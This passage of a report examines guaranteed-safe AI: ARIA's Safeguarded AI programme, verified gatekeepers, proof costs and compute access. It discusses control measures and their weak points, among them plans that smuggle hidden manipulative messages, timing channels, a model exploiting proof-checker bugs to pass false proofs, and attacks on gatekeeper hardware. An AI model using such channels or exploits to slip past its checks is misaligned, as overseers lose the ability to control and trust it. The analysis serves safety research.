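That leaves out much of what people use frontier models for. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Dalrymple's plan sets a target of more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that more secure software and infrastructure would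 limit the damage any uncontrolled AI could do. This second benefit does not depend on putting all AI behind gatekeepers, and it is probably the more realistic one.

A plan that passes every check could still carry a hidden message, such as one meant to manipulate its readers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification. The model can then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, the model's choice among them could convey 10 bits. A commenter pointed out that the time the model takes to answer could also carry information. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution, and giving advice is not one of them.

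A gatekeeper also controls only the actions that pass through it. Hatfield-Dodds notes that anyone can turn a tool that answers questions into an agent by running it in a loop and carrying out its suggestions. To address this, Omohundro proposes putting gatekeepers on the machines that AI might use, such as DNA synthesisers, so that the checks apply whichever model sends the request. The owners or makers of those machines would have to install the gatekeepers.

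### Physical attacks

A gatekeeper runs on hardware that someone can tamper with. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the chips' physical properties. Omohundro says that a proof about the software is enough if an attacker can only use the intended digital channels. Protecting against physical attacks requires a model of the device and proofs against a whole class of attackers, which he says goes beyond today's common practice.

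The proposed solution builds up from simple parts. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that checks that each action complies with a formal rule before carrying it out. Dalrymple and colleagues add sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, so that a compromised device can no longer pass as a genuine one. But a proof that a sensor detects tampering needs a model of tampering, and an attacker may use a method that the model leaves out. The objection about inaccurate world models therefore also applies to the gatekeeper's own hardware, though a chip is much smaller and better understood than a city or an economy.

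Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can tie a certificate to a particular device, but accepts that people also need grounds to trust the hardware itself. Omohundro, responding to Dickson, agrees with most of his specific points but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects adversaries to become much more powerful and AI to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, and he sees both as reasons to start building verified systems now.

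## How much compute and model access does this work need from a frontier project?

Most work on guaranteed-safe AI needs only API access to a frontier model, which lets researchers send inputs and receive outputs without having the weights. A team of two to four people might spend between £0.2 million and £1.3 million a year on computing. That is about 1% or less of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, and most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Proofs about the network itself need its weights, and some researchers want to train their own large model. A gatekeeper needs little computing, but only the people who control a system's outputs, or the equipment it acts on, can install one.

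| Task | Compute | Access to the frontier model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing languages for world models and specifications | Very little | None | Universities already do this |
| Writing world models and specifications | Small next to the cost of experts and measurements | API | Weak outside software |
| Writing proofs | About $300,000 for one very large proof | API, unless only an unreleased model is good enough | Strong in mathematics, growing in software |
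| Checking proofs | Small; 17 million lines took a day | None | Strong |
| Fine-tuning a model for these tasks | About 10^22–10^24 operations | Weights, though open ones may do | ARIA planned this, then cancelled it |
| Installing a gatekeeper | Small | Control of deployment | Verified parts exist for ordinary software |
| Verifying a frontier model's weights | At least 10^24 operations per prompt | Weights, and for some methods control of training | No method works at this size |

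### ARIA's change of course

The best evidence about access comes from Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The programme began with a plan to adapt a frontier model but later dropped that plan.

Under Dalrymple's original plan, researchers would copy a frontier model and fine-tune each copy for a different job. One would help experts write world models and specifications, another would reason about those models, a third would search for proofs that a plan is safe, and a fourth would become the controller. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but changes this deep require access to the model's weights.

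ARIA set aside £18 million for a single British non-profit to do this work in 2026 and 2027. In its June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA also required at least £3.6 million from other funders. The non-profit would have to work in a secure environment and take serious measures to prevent leaks of model weights. In an early notice, ARIA extended these protections to most concrete algorithmic ideas. ARIA wanted this secrecy because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

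ARIA left applicants to propose how much compute they would use and how they would get it without compromising their governance, but the budget limits how much they could buy. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and a pound is worth $1.30, the full £21.6 million would buy about 14 million GPU-hours, or 2 × 10^25 operations, with nothing left for salaries. That is a fifth of a 10^26-operation training run, so the plan always relied on a model that someone else had already trained.

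ARIA's April 2025 call asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools could already do each job, and to predict how much general progress in AI would improve the results. ARIA cancelled the award shortly after applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants, because general models would soon have many of the necessary skills.

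The £18 million went to the programme's tools instead. These include a common language for world models and proofs, a database that many AI agents can work on at once, and interfaces that let people steer and audit the agents' work. Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and her May 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity work and, according to its programme page, is now funding eight projects. It dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy networks.

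ARIA gives another reason for that last decision. The physical applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it as a general chat service. This purpose made most sense if developers kept high-risk models from the public, and ARIA now considers that assumption false.

This history supports the view that researchers do not need a specially adapted frontier model, but it reflects funders' judgement, not an experiment. Cybersecurity also needs a simpler world model than most applications. ARIA's May 2026 call limits the problem to code running on hardware that an attacker can reach by sending bits, and excludes phishing, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels. ARIA gave up fine-tuning around the same time that it set aside the physical systems whose world models are hardest to write.

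### Can general models write the proofs?

Dalrymple's forecast has held up very well for proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that it took about six weeks to produce and fills 175,187 files. Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

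Nobody has read the whole proof, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. Confidence in it comes from the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on the same kind of small, trusted checker.

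The best cost figure comes from a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's agents wrote in 11 days using about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices these at $50 per million, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which gives $300,000. Anthropic used an internal model of roughly similar ability, so its cost was probably lower. For comparison, a mathematician had a five-year grant of £1 million for the same task. The agents' first attempt failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together, but about 7% of the lines that mattered came from those failed runs.

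A second, much weaker figure comes from a reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). The reader puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations at $1–2 million, without giving a source. The reader compares this with an estimate that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same formalisation, and reckons that would cost about ten times as much.

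Software proofs also used to take a great deal of labour. ARIA's call cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines that took about 27 person-years to verify, or about 340 lines per person-year. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, put verified software into vehicles including a helicopter, and expert attackers could not break the software.

AI has started to reduce the effort required. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which a model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. General models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Lean figure is probably out of date, since Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters, 2026) describes a larger piece of work done in Lean a year later. A team at the organisation behind Lean used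 general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the zlib compression library in Lean. The team also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

### Proving theorems and modelling the world

All of these tasks started from a statement somebody had already written. The Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before Alpöge's proof existed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion matched Mathlib's version. The zlib specification fits in one sentence. No library contains an agreed statement of what it means to run a power grid safely. Skill at proofs also cannot establish a limit on demand like the one in the two-town grid example.

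Opinions differ on how far the new mathematical ability extends. Understanding AI suggests it may not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". World models are partly testable. A forecast of tomorrow's demand can be tested tomorrow, but a claim about the worst day in ten years takes much longer to test. So models may learn to describe normal conditions long before anyone can trust them about rare ones, which matter most for safety.

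The work also involves gathering knowledge from industry. In one of ARIA's projects, which models pharmaceutical supply chains, a team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before choosing its applications. Better AI models could help conduct and summarise such interviews, but the knowledge would still come from the people interviewed. For a power grid, the important data belongs to the operator, not to a frontier project.

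Even software can lack a usable world model. According to ARIA's call, documents hundreds of pages long typically describe the behaviour of a processor's instructions only in prose, and people discover the ambiguities when two implementations behave differently. Somebody has to turn that text into mathematics and decide what the ambiguous passages mean.

People also have to read and understand the world model, which could otherwise be wrong without anyone noticing. They don't need to understand a 17-million-line proof if a checker accepts it. Ammann's thesis argues that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust increasingly rests on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Expert time is therefore the scarce resource for this part of the work.

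The underlying theory needs even less from a frontier project. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, on subjects such as probability, logic and category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together). Only one project's title mentions neural networks.

### A budget for a small team

A realistic budget can be based largely on ARIA's cybersecurity call, which allows £2.5–3.5 million per project for 10 to 15 months. ARIA expects nearly all of this to pay for a team of two to four people and their computing. It estimates that computing will cost an average of up to £200,000 per eight-week sprint.

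1. Fifteen months have room for eight sprints, so computing costs at most £1.6 million. This leaves £0.9–1.9 million for staff and everything else, or about £0.7–1.5 million a year.
2. A year has 6.5 sprints, so ARIA's allowance for computing comes to £1.3 million a year. At $50 per million output tokens, that would buy about 34 billion tokens.
3. A team that needs less might do one job a year on the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem. That takes six billion tokens and costs about £0.23 million.
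4. A team could also keep agents working all year at the rate of the Fermat project. This would take 199 billion tokens and cost about £7.7 million.

| Per year | Low | High (ARIA's allowance) | Agents working non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 34 billion | 199 billion |
| Computing | £0.23 million | £1.3 million | £7.7 million |
| Staff and other costs | £0.72 million | £1.5 million | £1.5 million |
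| Total | £0.95 million | £2.8 million | £9.2 million |

These figures leave out input tokens, which cost less each but could raise the bill considerably because agents constantly reread their files. A team could lower the bill by using a cheaper model for routine steps, and a frontier project that donated the computing would not have to charge itself the list price.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. At $2 an hour, this is about $140 million, or £107 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. ARIA's computing allowance for one team is about 1.2% of that, and the low case is 0.2%. The programme's entire £59 million budget, which covers mid-2024 to the end of 2027, would pay for just over half of the run.

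The difference is much larger in operations than in money. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter needs about two operations. Producing 34 billion tokens with a model like that takes about 7 × 10^21 operations, or one 14,000th of the training run. A model ten times as large would still use less than 0.1%. The share is higher in money because the list price also covers the developer's other costs and profit, and GPUs usually produce text less efficiently than they train.

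A frontier project could therefore support dozens of such teams without noticeably delaying its own models.

### Work that needs weights or much more compute

Methods that alter a network or explain its workings mostly need access to its weights, and some also need control over its training. Researchers can develop many of these methods on open-weight models. A frontier project has to provide access only when the aim is to prove something about its own closed model. Compute could then become a serious obstacle. A CROWN pass for one prompt would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, more than 500 times the number the high-case team needs to generate a year's tokens.

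Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Training a model on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, so fine-tuning Kimi K3 on ten billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 operations and cost less than $10,000 at the assumed prices. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and learns from the successful ones, would take about 8 × 10^23 operations for a trillion tokens and cost over $1 million. Memory is the bigger practical problem. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes for every parameter, including the inactive ones, so Kimi K3 would occupy about 560 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A well-funded team could rent these, and would need a frontier project's weights only if the open models proved too weak.

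Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would need more. Bengio was the scientific director of ARIA's programme and founded LawZero, the non-profit developing the system. Scientist AI is meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that an operator can block the action if the estimate is too high. Dalrymple's original plan also allowed for neural networks that estimate such probabilities. These estimates are weaker than proofs, but they can cover questions for which nobody has a formal specification.

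The design involves training a large model for this purpose. If that took 10^26 operations, training would cost about $140 million at the assumed prices, and a model that needed a tenth as many operations would cost $14 million. The smaller model may not be good enough, because a guardrail has to predict the consequences of a frontier model's plans. In that case, the guardrail's compute needs would grow as frontier models advance. Starting from an open-weight model would save most of the cost, though the guardrail might inherit that model's faults. This work has the strongest claim, of all the work discussed here, to a sizeable share of a frontier project's compute.

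Proofs can also require a lot of inference (running a trained model) when a system constantly needs new ones. A grid operator who approves a plan every five minutes needs about 105,000 proofs a year. If each proof takes 20,000 output tokens and costs $1, the yearly bill is $105,000. At two million tokens per proof, the bill rises to $10.5 million, and the model still has to finish each proof within five minutes. An operator would probably use AI once to find a general form of proof for the grid, then have an ordinary program fill in the numbers.

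Another possible obstacle is that the strongest models may not be available through an API. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann proof. A model customers could buy might have been enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the internal one was only about as capable as Fable 5.1.

But researchers would not need direct access to an internal model. They could send a specification to the frontier project, which would run the model in a closed environment and return only the program and its proof. ARIA's original plan gave "securely boxed" AI a similar role. The researchers would check the proof themselves. The checker has to be very reliable, because a model that searches hard for acceptable proofs may find a bug that lets a false one through. ARIA therefore lists a verified proof checker among the targets it would like teams to attempt.

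### Authority over deployment

A gatekeeper like the one in the grid example needs very little compute. ARIA's call describes two related components that a small team could try to verify.

One is an output path for AI systems. Every piece of text, tool call or command would have to pass through a fixed series of checks before leaving the system, and the proof would show that no output can bypass them. It would not show that the checks are effective, so it would remain valid even if one of them were a classifier that misses half of all dangerous requests.

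The other is a restricted environment for AI agents. Each agent receives unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and network addresses, and can do nothing without them. The proof shows that even if an attacker takes over an agent, the damage is limited to what the agent's permissions allow. An agent with permission to send email could still send harmful messages.

To prove that no route bypasses the checks, the team needs the code of the system that runs the model and controls its connections, but not the model's weights. Few companies would want to show outsiders that code, but they could do the work themselves and publish the specification and proof. ARIA requires its own teams to publish theirs.

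Who has to agree to a gatekeeper depends on where it is installed. A battery's owner can install one on it without asking the AI's developer. A company that sells API access can put one between its models and its customers. When a frontier project uses its own agents internally, for example to write code or do research, only the project can restrict them. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without a gatekeeper.

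Dalrymple originally hoped for a much broader commitment, in which the leading developers and states would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. His plan includes a simple game-theoretic model of when they would agree. He assumed that people then expected this approach to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI, which gives nobody a reason to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, making cooperation a rational choice. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann considers a timely international consensus less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

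A frontier project run by a state would have some advantages, because the state could require gatekeepers on power stations and other infrastructure and let cleared researchers work with the weights inside a secure facility. If several states ran a project together, each could check every proof on its own computers, without having the weights or trusting the others' experts. They would still need evidence that a proof is about the system actually running, which Ammann's thesis treats as an open problem.

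### What a few months would allow

ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and they use the last week to review the results and choose the next target. The Riemann proof took about six weeks and the Fermat proof 11 days, so the time needed to write proofs no longer rules out such a schedule.

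Within a few months, a team could realistically verify a software component whose job is already well defined. ARIA's examples include the part of a server that handles SSH, a standard method of remote login. Its specification would start from published standards, and the proof would cover every message an attacker could send before logging in. A team could also build a gatekeeper with a very narrow rule, such as one that lets a DNA synthesiser make only sequences on an approved list, or a verified output path for a new and fairly simple AI service. Adding a verified output path to a large existing service would probably take longer, because the team would first have to find every route by which outputs leave the service.

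ARIA's more general tools have a longer schedule. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the budget for the software platform and its interfaces as £14.2 million, with projects lasting 27 and 30 months. AI may shorten these projects, since much of the work is programming. Setting up a new organisation is harder to speed up. ARIA opened the first call for the cancelled machine-learning award in April 2025 and planned to announce its choice that December, before any research had started.

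Testing a world model of a physical system takes time, and more compute can't shorten it. The 104 error-free days in the grid example would take up more than half of the time before a six-month deadline. The team would have to start recording in the first weeks with an early version of the model, and a serious mistake in the model would restart the count.
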